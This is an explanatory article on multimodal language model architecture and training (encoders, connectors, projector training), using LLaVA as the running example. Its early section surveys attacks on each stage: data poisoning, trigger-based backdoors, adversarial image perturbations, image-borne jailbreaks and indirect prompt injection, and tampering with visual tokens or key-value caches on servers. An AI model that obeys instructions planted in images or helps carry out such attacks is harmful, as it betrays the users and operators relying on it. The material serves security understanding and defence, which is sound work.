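# How Multimodal Language Models Are Trained, and Where Each Stage Can Be Attacked

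## What are the parts of a multimodal language model, and what can an attacker reach?

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. The models discussed here answer in text. For example, if a user supplies a photograph of a street and types "What colour is the truck?", the model writes "red". Research papers also call these models vision-language models or multimodal large language models.

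Most multimodal language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector passes those vectors to a language model. The language model, usually one already trained on text alone, writes the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these systems, describes the same sequence as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

Different groups often make the parts at different times, from data that nobody has looked through in full. An attacker can therefore interfere in several places, for instance by altering pictures on the web before a developer collects them or by uploading a picture made to mislead the model, though other failures happen without an attacker.

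The running example is LLaVA, an openly released model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It joins CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, to Vicuna, an open language model. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which processes images at higher resolution. LLaVA is old for the field, but security researchers still experiment on it, and newer models keep its layout. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, also consists of an encoder, a projection layer and a language model, according to *CoVeR* (2026).

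### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 first pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. The encoder cuts the square into patches 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 divided by 14 is 24, the patches form a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

The encoder's first layer multiplies each patch's 588 numbers by a table of weights to get one vector. Weights are the numbers inside a network that are adjusted during training. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights.

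At this point the vector for a patch showing the truck's wheel carries information about that patch only. Attention mixes in the rest of the picture. From each patch's vector, an attention layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the wheel's query with the keys of all 576 patches, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and updates the wheel's vector with a blend of the values in those proportions. In symbols,

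$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. After many such layers the wheel's vector also reflects the bonnet, the road and the snow. The encoder's output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, still one for every position in the grid.

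The figure of 576 depends on the resolution, the patch size and any later merging. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes a smaller count in InternVL3.5. Its encoder turns a 448-pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, and the model then merges each block of four into one, which leaves 256. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, encodes up to five views of an image separately, which produces at most 2,880 vectors in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes.

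### From visual tokens to an answer

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then uses a table to convert each token into a vector called an embedding. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that each embedding in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 numbers. The encoder's vectors have only 1,024, so the language model cannot take them directly as input.

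The connector closes the gap. LLaVA uses a projector, a connector that maps each image vector into the space of the word embeddings. In the original model it was a single table of weights $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v).$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is its output, and $H_v$ is the set of vectors that the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 replaced $W$ with a small two-layer network. Each vector in $H_v$ is called a visual token. It represents part of the image, and the language model processes it like the vector of a word. Some papers also use the term for the encoder's output before projection. If the question takes up eight tokens, the sequence has 584 entries, not counting the fixed text that frames a conversation, and 576 of them (nearly 99 per cent) come from the image.

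The language model in this version has 32 layers. These also use attention, but each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. At the end of the sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, say "red", appends it and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that means stop. Servers store the keys and values already computed in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step.

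During training, the model sees an image, a question and a correct answer of $K$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_K$. The next-token loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i}).$$

If the model gave "red" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation works for pixels, so someone who has the weights can find small changes to a picture that would push the answer in a chosen direction. This is the main reason that having the weights matters to an attacker. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way, because a word can only be replaced with another whole word.

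Liu and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so the visual tokens have no target of their own. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the image side therefore learns only through text. For example, a caption about people holding a large flag provides little training signal for preserving the flag's colour. LLaVA's training also keeps the encoder frozen, meaning its weights don't change, so any flaw in the CLIP weights, accidental or planted, remains in the finished model.

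### Attacks and faults

Five terms recur below. Their definitions stay close to those in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model misbehaves. An attacker might add several hundred photographs of one make of truck, captioned as another make, to a public collection. A model trained on the collection might then confuse the two. NIST also uses the term for tampering with the model's weights.

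A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST's example of a trigger is a square of white pixels. A backdoored model might correctly report a truck in a photograph of a street, but report that the street is empty when the square is in the corner. Tests on ordinary photographs would therefore miss the backdoor. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but many poisoning attacks involve no trigger.

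An adversarial perturbation changes the input without changing the model. The attacker computes a small change $\delta$ to the image, often capping the change to any pixel value at $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the model now outputs "a bus".

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later processes. A model trained on daytime photographs may miss a truck in a dashboard camera image taken on a foggy night.

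A jailbreak is an input meant to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. For example, if the model refuses a typed request for help with a crime, a user might get an answer by putting the same request into a picture. The term covers any method used for this purpose, including adversarial perturbations and distribution shift. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes work that used distribution shift, in which researchers got past the model's safeguards by transforming harmful requests into unfamiliar forms.

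Poisoning happens during training, while perturbations and jailbreaks happen during use. Backdoors involve both stages. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. Jain and colleagues report an exception, a backdoor that is triggered whenever the conversation turns to a certain object. An innocent user can trigger it without any further action by the attacker.

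Whether anyone intended a flaw is a separate question from when it was introduced. The NIST taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, which suits a catalogue of attacks but would omit much of what goes wrong in multimodal models. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a language model on harmless questions about images can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Checking where data came from helps against poisoning but not against faults caused by data that nobody tampered with.

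### Who can touch what

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about the model. Ye and colleagues define three types. A white-box attacker has the weights, architecture and gradients. A grey-box attacker has only part of this information, such as the architecture or some intermediate features. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

These labels suit a model made in one piece better than one assembled from parts. An attacker may have downloaded the exact encoder a company uses but know nothing about the company's language model. Jain and colleagues describe an attack on Google's Bard chatbot in which researchers computed misleading images using encoders they could inspect, then sent the images to Bard, whose internals they could not see. The survey lists one poisoning method, Shadowcast, under all three levels of knowledge. For each part, it is clearer to ask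 separately what an attacker can reach and what the attacker must know.

| Within the attacker's reach | When | What the attacker can do | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Training | Post or replace pictures and captions that developers will collect | Which sites or published link lists developers use; a similar public model helps for rehearsal |
| Fine-tuning data | Training | Slip bad examples into a smaller, curated set | The format of the examples and the task; not necessarily the final weights |
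| Published weights | Training and use | Offer a tampered encoder or model for download; compute misleading images on a private copy; retrain that copy to remove refusals | Everything about the published part, perhaps nothing about the parts that others add |
| Input images | Use | Upload a picture, or leave it where a model will read it | Anything from nothing (a picture with writing in it) to the full weights (a perturbation computed directly) |
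| Internal states on a server or in transit | Use | Read or replace visual tokens or cached keys and values | Where the states are and how the system arranges them; in some tests, nothing about the weights |

An attacker can tamper with web training data without any contact with the model's developer. Publishers often release an image collection as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that someone can buy a domain on the list and change what it serves. If the publisher also releases a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a developer can detect the change.

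Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so each example has more influence. The original LLaVA used 158,000 examples at this stage, and LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000. The original LLaVA's set was also harder for an attacker to insert examples into, because a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from existing captions and object positions. Projects that accept examples from many contributors are more exposed.

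Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and in LLaVA the visual tokens are in the same sequence as the question. An attacker who isn't the user can therefore write an instruction into an image and wait for someone else to upload it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

Most published research is about attacks that involve images and happen while the model is in use. Jain and colleagues tabulate the experiments of 65 studies, of which 58 involve images or video and only 11 concern training. Thirty-six assume a black-box attacker and 16 a white-box one. These counts of peer-reviewed papers reflect what researchers find convenient to study, not how often each attack happens.

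Internal states have drawn less attention. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) list where they can leak: caches, debugging logs, plugins, and links between a device that runs the encoder and a server that runs the language model. Their attacker reads these states but doesn't alter them. It knows which kind of visual token it has obtained and trains a decoder on similar images, without the model's weights. The decoder recovered short codes printed on document pages from two models that have no separate encoder, in 42 of 48 cases for one and 46 of 48 for the other. It recovered none from LLaVA-1.5 and two other models with encoders, though a stronger decoder might do better.

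Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied an attacker on the link between device and server who corrupts a tenth of the visual tokens. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 88.39 to 0.08 per cent. A score so close to zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The damage varied widely between models, even within one family. Under the same attack, InternVL3.5-38B fell only from 86.99 to 86.22 per cent, while the smaller InternVL3.5-4B fell from 81.03 to 25.00. The attack requires a link without effective encryption and integrity checks.

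Someone who can write to the server's memory can exert finer control. In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) left the photograph unchanged but replaced the encoder's output vectors over one object in LLaVA-1.5-7B with random vectors that shared the statistics of a different object. In one example, the model reported three giraffes in place of a truck on a snowy street. When asked directly about the object that was not in the photograph, the unedited model answered "no" in 98 per cent of cases, and the edited model answered "yes" in 88 per cent. Bhattacharjee presents this as a way to study and edit models. Using it as an attack would require a compromised serving component, so someone who can only supply images could not do it.

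An attacker can also target the key-value cache. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) shows that overwriting the cache can redirect a model's text without changing the visible prompt, most reliably when the change is in the later layers. This also requires access to the server, but an attacker can use an image to influence the cache without that access. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026), a malicious image still influences later answers after the system hides it from the model partway through a conversation, because the model computed the keys and values of the intervening text while it could still attend to the image.

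## How does a vision encoder learn to represent images?

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. It turns patches into vectors and mixes them through attention, as described above, but it also needs two other components.

Attention on its own ignores where a patch is. If someone shuffled the patches, each would end up with the same output as before. The network therefore adds a position embedding to each patch vector, a learned vector for that place in the grid. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token stands for no patch. It gathers information from all of them, and its final value represents the whole image. In symbols,

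$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}},$$

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the pixel values of patch $i$, $E$ is the table of weights that turns them into a vector, and $E_{\text{pos}}$ contains the position embeddings. In each layer $\ell$, MSA runs several attention calculations in parallel, MLP is a small network applied to each vector separately, and LN rescales the numbers in each vector. The MSA and MLP steps each add their result to their input. The "Large" version has 24 layers and about 300 million weights. LLaVA's encoder is a ViT-L/14, a Large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches.

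Convolutional networks, an older design, combine neighbouring pixels by construction. A vision transformer has to learn from data which patches are neighbours, so it needs more images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, their models scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million labelled images from a private Google collection, their largest model reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 for a convolutional network pretrained on the same collection. Labels on that scale are hard to obtain, but the web has many images that already have captions.

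### CLIP: matching images to captions

Most encoders in this field derive from CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from public websites. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each one.

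The first network tested in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, predicted an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words the caption contained, in any order. Replacing word prediction with matching images to captions made training a further four times as efficient.

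CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. For a batch of $N$ pairs, they produce one vector per image and one per caption, all scaled to length one. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

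The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

Suppose the batch has two pairs, with these invented similarities:

| | "a red truck in the snow" | "a dog on a beach" |
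|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the truck | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photograph of the dog | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the scores become 3 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 2.5 in the second. For the truck photograph, the right caption gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.881$, which contributes $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$ to the loss. For the dog photograph, the right caption gets 0.622, which contributes 0.474. In the columns, the right photograph gets a probability of 0.731 for the truck caption and 0.818 for the dog caption, which contribute 0.313 and 0.201. The loss is the average of the four contributions, 0.279. Equal probabilities for every pairing would give 0.693.

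Most of the loss comes from the dog photograph, whose vector is too close to the truck caption's. Training will mainly push those two vectors apart and pull the dog photograph's vector towards that of its own caption. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest Radford and colleagues allowed, the same similarities give a loss of about 0.002, so there would be little left to correct. They started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it.

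The actual batches had 32,768 pairs, so the encoder had to match each image to its own caption among 32,767 wrong ones. But the loss still depends only on telling captions apart. If only one caption in the batch is about a red truck, the encoder can match it to its image without recording how many wheels are visible. Missing details like this lead to some of the perception errors in finished models.

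### SigLIP: one decision per pair

In CLIP, every probability depends on all the other captions or images in the batch. SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, instead treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no decision:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(y_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

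Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the image and caption belong together and −1 if they don't. Training adjusts the scale $t$ and the offset $b$. With $t = 10$ and $b = -2$, the two matching pairs above contribute 0.313 (truck) and 0.474 (dog). The truck photograph with the dog caption contributes 0.313, and the dog photograph with the truck caption contributes 0.693. The sum of all four divided by two is 0.897. This isn't comparable with CLIP's 0.279 because the two formulas measure different things. No term needs a total over the whole batch, so many machines can share a large batch and work through it in blocks.

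SigLIP 2 followed in 2025. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a hybrid because it combines matching with caption writing and also trains the features of individual patches. SigLIP 2's training covered 40 billion image-text samples, counting repeats.

### DINO: learning without captions

The DINO family of encoders learns from images alone. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. A program cuts several crops from one photograph, such as one showing a whole truck and another showing only a wheel and some snow. The student processes one crop and the teacher another, and the loss falls as the student's output for the class token approaches the teacher's. Gradient descent updates only the student, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

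DINOv2 adds two terms. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, who trained an encoder with this recipe, write the total as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}.$$

For the iBOT term, the program hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's output at those positions. The KoLeo term spreads the vectors of different images apart. The formula doesn't involve words, so the connection to language has to come from later training.

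### Writing captions

A generative encoder learns by helping to generate captions. In Cap, the simplest version, the encoder passes its features to a text decoder, and both are trained with the next-token loss from the previous section, computed on the caption. Developers then discard the decoder. A variant, CapPa, gives a weight of 0.75 to a harder task in which the decoder predicts all the caption's tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. The decoder can't use "a red truck in the" to predict "snow", so it has to rely on the image.

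Fang and colleagues dropped the decoder. Their encoder, GenLIP, is a single transformer that processes the patches followed by the caption, and predicts each caption token itself. This design created a shortcut in which the network put most of the information about a picture into a few positions. That was enough for writing captions but left little information in the other patch vectors. A classifier using the frozen features of one such model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Adding a learned gate that scales the output of each attention layer raised this to at least 83.1 per cent.

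### Why models use the patch grid

CLIP's loss uses one vector per image, but LLaVA-1.5 discards that vector and keeps the 576 patch vectors. A single vector has to summarise the image before the question is known. With patch vectors, a language model asked about the colour of a truck can use the vectors for the patches that show it.

LLaVA takes the grid from the encoder's next-to-last layer. CLIP's loss helps explain this choice. The loss uses only the class token's output from the last layer, so nothing directly trains the patch vectors that come out of that layer. The patch vectors one layer earlier do affect the loss, because the class token draws on them in the last layer. Liu and colleagues tested both layers in the original LLaVA, and the last one scored 0.96 points lower on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They suspected that the last layer held more global and abstract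 information. The explanation based on CLIP's loss doesn't apply to DINOv2, whose iBOT term trains the final patch vectors directly.

### How encoders compare inside a multimodal model

An encoder's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how useful it will be to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) compared encoders' rankings on such classification tests with their rankings after full multimodal training. The rank correlations were only 0.48 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

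Their experiment is the broadest comparison of encoders so far. They attached 70 encoder configurations to each of three small language models and trained the resulting 210 multimodal models with the LLaVA recipe. The researchers first trained a two-layer projector on 558,000 captioned images while the encoder stayed frozen, then trained the projector and language model together on LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set. They used the next-to-last layer of encoders trained with captions and the last layer of the others. They tested each model on up to 1,000 questions from each of 11 benchmarks.

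The table shows five of the configurations, all Large-sized and attached to Qwen2.5-1.5B. TextVQA has questions about writing in photographs, DocVQA about scanned documents, and GQA about objects and how they relate. POPE has questions about whether a named object is present.

| Encoder | Training objective | TextVQA | DocVQA | GQA | POPE | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, 512 pixels | Matching and captioning | 45.45 | 25.07 | 55.08 | 91.39 | 54.47 |
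| SigLIP 2, 256 pixels | Matching and captioning | 38.19 | 15.44 | 51.32 | 89.32 | 50.76 |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | Matching | 32.56 | 14.17 | 51.32 | 89.18 | 49.76 |
| Pixio | Rebuilding pixels | 11.23 | 8.26 | 53.96 | 90.08 | 45.95 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 10.77 | 7.93 | 49.80 | 89.85 | 43.08 |

Encoders trained with captions outperform image-only encoders mainly on questions that require reading. On GQA and POPE, the image-only encoders come close to CLIP or beat it. Resolution also matters. Increasing it from 256 to 512 pixels raised SigLIP 2's score on documents by almost ten points, far more than the gap between its 256-pixel version and CLIP.

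The best encoder also depended on the language model. Versions of SigLIP 2 scored highest with Qwen3-1.7B (54.56) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (54.97), while MetaCLIP 2, a CLIP successor from Meta, scored highest with SmolLM2-1.7B (45.93). Some individual scores are suspect. With Qwen3-1.7B, the 512-pixel SigLIP 2 in the table averaged 39.19, while the 384-pixel version reached 52.56. That gap looks more like the result of a failed training run than a weakness of the encoder.

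Yang and colleagues held the multimodal training constant, but their encoders differed in training data and resolution as well as objective, and none of them was trained only to write captions. Brown and colleagues isolated the objective in November 2026 by training the same 400-million-weight encoder in four ways, with the same source images and computing budget. They then trained each encoder further together with a 1.7-billion-weight language model.

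| Objective | General questions | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (DINOv2 recipe) | 60.6 | 41.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 49.3 |
| Captioning (Cap) | 58.6 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Matching (CLIP recipe) | 59.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| Captioning (CapPa) | 58.7 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 50.1 | 47.2 |

Here the self-supervised encoder ranks first, helped by a clear lead on vision-centric questions, which test skills such as judging depth and counting. Its weakness at reading text has almost disappeared. The most likely reason is that Brown and colleagues kept updating the encoder, on far more image-text data than LLaVA uses, so it could still learn what its pretraining had left out. An encoder made with the same recipe scored only 11.92 on TextVQA when Yang and colleagues kept it frozen. Freezing also hurt the CLIP-style encoder,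 lowering its score on text and charts from 40.3 to 36.6. The differences between objectives are small, and even an encoder with no pretraining, trained from scratch alongside the language model, averaged 49.0.

For frozen encoders, the evidence favours training to write captions over training to match them to images. Fang and colleagues trained three encoders on the same two billion samples and attached them to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over 14 benchmarks, SigLIP averaged 54.4, OpenVision 2 (an encoder with a text decoder) 55.9, and their own GenLIP 57.2. GenLIP's lead over SigLIP was largest on charts, where it scored 35.0 and SigLIP 26.1. However, their captions were detailed descriptions written by a model, which give a caption-writing encoder more to learn from than the short web texts that Brown and colleagues used. On chest X-rays, *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026)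 reports that captioning also beats both CLIP-style and SigLIP-style matching when the objective applies to the whole image, but that the ranking changes when it applies to regions.

Few new models use the original CLIP. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2 and continues training it. According to Brown and colleagues, the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. They also note that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million weights.

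## How are image features connected to the language model?

The encoder's patch vectors and the language model's word embeddings come from separate training runs, so they differ in length and occupy different regions. Researchers call the distance between those regions the modality gap, which a later section links to weaker refusals.

The four common connector designs differ mainly in how many visual tokens they add and how many new weights the developer has to train. With any of them, if the developer freezes the language model, it processes text-only requests exactly as it did before the connector was added. This isn't guaranteed for requests that include an image.

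### Projectors

LLaVA-1.5 applies the same two-layer network to each patch vector $x$ separately:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096. The function $\phi$, called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. $W_2$ then produces the 4,096 numbers of the visual token. $W_1$ holds 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights, $W_2$ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ together add 8,192. The total is about 21 million, or 0.3 per cent of the 7B model.

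The projector processes each patch separately, so 576 patches become 576 visual tokens. Any comparison between patches, such as those showing the truck's wheel and the road, has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

The second layer may not improve performance. *PaliGemma* (2024), which describes a Google model that joins SigLIP to the language model Gemma, compares connectors with one and two layers. When the developers trained all the weights, the average scores were 77.2 with one layer and 77.1 with two. When they trained only the connector in the first stage, the scores were 70.7 with one layer and 69.7 with two.

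Some projectors also merge neighbouring patches. The projectors in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) pool each two-by-two block of patches into one token and have between 12 million and 310 million weights, depending on the language model.

Most developers who use projectors also train the language model at some point. LLaVA's developers froze the language model while they trained the projector, then updated both, which can also change the model's answers to text-only questions. MiniGPT-4 is an exception. *The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that its developers trained only a linear layer in both stages.

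### Query-based resamplers

A resampler condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors. It starts from $M$ learned vectors called queries, which are the same for every image. In each layer, the queries collect information from the encoder's output $Z$ through attention:

$$Q' = Q + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(ZW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)ZW_v.$$

The rows of $Q$ are the queries, and $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are new weight matrices. The output has $M$ rows regardless of how many patches the image has.

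Salesforce's BLIP-2, from 2023, uses a resampler called the Q-Former, which has about 188 million weights and 32 queries that also exchange information with one another. A linear layer then maps the 32 results to the width of the language model, which stays frozen throughout. DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, uses a Perceiver Resampler with about 194 million weights and 64 queries. Its queries attend to the image vectors and to one another in a single step.

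Processing 32 image tokens takes much less compute than processing 576, but the Q-Former in BLIP-2 selects which information to keep without access to the question. If it discards the details of a truck's number plate, the language model can't recover them. InstructBLIP, a successor, reduces this problem by also giving the question to the Q-Former.

Evidence is divided on how much the choice of connector matters. *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined four encoders and compared ways of passing their features to Vicuna-7B. On questions about text and charts, a resampler scored 27.1, a projector applied to the joined features scored 50.1, and the paper's own design, which ties each query to one region of the image, scored 55.2. By contrast, *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of connector made little difference. It compared learned queries, averaging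 of neighbouring patches, and a convolutional connector called the C-Abstractor, each with 64 or 144 tokens. More tokens and higher resolution helped with every connector.

The amount of training probably explains much of this. A resampler has to learn from its training data which image features its queries should attend to. McKinzie and colleagues used more than two billion captioned images, whereas Tong and colleagues used about two million examples in all. They also gave the resampler four sets of features to condense, which is harder than condensing the single set in *MM1*.

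A connector can also shorten the sequence without a resampler, by averaging neighbouring patches. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024) lists one that reduces 576 tokens to 144 this way.

### Gated cross-attention

Flamingo doesn't put its 64 image vectors into the input sequence. New layers inside the language model read them instead:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttn}(h, V), \qquad h'' = h' + \tanh(\beta)\,\text{FFN}(h').$$

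Here $h$ is the vector at one text position, $V$ holds the image vectors, and FFN is a small network applied at each position. In cross-attention, the query comes from the text and the keys and values come from the image. When the model is about to write the truck's colour, the vector at that position can therefore draw on the image vectors that encode that colour.

The gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are single numbers that start at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new layers initially leave the language model's output unchanged. Training then opens the gates gradually, so the untrained layers don't disrupt a working model.

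Cross-attention needs far more new weights than a projector. The largest Flamingo adds about 10 billion weights to a frozen language model of 70 billion. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, from 2024, also uses gated cross-attention, but without a resampler. The 11B version adds eight layers of about 220 million weights each to Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 1.7 billion. The new layers read up to 6,404 image vectors per picture, none of which take up space in the text sequence. Meta kept the language model frozen during image training so that developers could replace the text-only model with the vision model and get the same text behavior.

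### Injection into several layers

The connectors in LLaVA and BLIP-2 deliver the image once, at the language model's input, and take it from a single encoder layer. Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also draws on earlier encoder layers, whose features are closer to edges and textures. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how. A two-layer projector, which its developers call a merger, turns each two-by-two block of the encoder's output into one visual token. Three more mergers do the same with features from three other levels of the encoder. The model adds their outputs to the visual tokens' vectors in its first three layers:

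$$h_\ell^{\text{img}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{img}} + M_\ell\big(z^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, 2, 3.$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}$ holds the features from one encoder level and $M_\ell$ is the merger for that level. This method, adapted from DeepStack, adds to existing vectors, so it doesn't lengthen the sequence. A 64 by 64 grid of features still gives 1,024 visual tokens. In the 8B model, each merger has about 40 million weights. The original DeepStack used several resolutions of the image instead of several encoder levels.

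In *Cambrian-1*, Tong and colleagues let layers throughout the language model read the image features again, which raised the model's score on text and charts only from 55.2 to 55.5.

| Design | Example | Visual tokens in the sequence | New weights | Language model frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 21 million | During projector training only |
| Query-based resampler | BLIP-2 | 32 | About 190 million | Throughout |
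| Gated cross-attention | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | None | About 1.7 billion | Throughout |
| Injection into several layers | Qwen3-VL-8B | One per four image features | About 160 million | During merger training only |

Once developers unfreeze the language model, further training can damage its text abilities. *VILA* (2024) reports that adding text-only examples to instruction tuning helps repair this damage.

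### Is projector training necessary?

The LLaVA recipe first trains only the projector, on 558,000 captioned images, then updates the language model as well during instruction tuning. In the first stage, the gradient passes back through the frozen language model to the projector, and one pass through the images takes about 2,200 updates. Qwen3-VL also starts by training only its mergers, on about 67 billion tokens.

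Researchers disagree about whether this stage is necessary. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, rebuilt LLaVA-1.5, then skipped the stage and went straight to instruction tuning with a randomly initialised projector. The combined score over 12 benchmarks rose slightly, and training cost 20 to 25 per cent less. In *LLaVA-Gemma* (2024), however, skipping the stage almost always lowered the scores of small Gemma models.

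Tong and colleagues found that the effect of training the projector on image-text pairs depends on the encoder. They compared no projector training with training on LLaVA's 558,000 pairs and on 1.2 million pairs from another collection. With OpenAI's CLIP, average scores were 48.37, 49.03 and 50.49, respectively. With DFN-CLIP ViT-H, a larger CLIP-style encoder, the average rose from 36.79 without projector training to 50.62 with 558,000 pairs. With the Large version of SigLIP, training on the same 558,000 pairs lowered the average from 48.80 to 48.11.

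### How much data a projector needs

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (October 2026), Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues examined what the stage accomplishes. They first varied the number of pairs. To make many training runs practical, they used CLIP with MobileLLaMA, a language model of only 1.4 billion weights. Every version then got the same instruction tuning on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples.

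| Share of the 558,000 pairs | Average of 16 benchmarks | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.9 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 33.6 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 35.5 | 15.4 |
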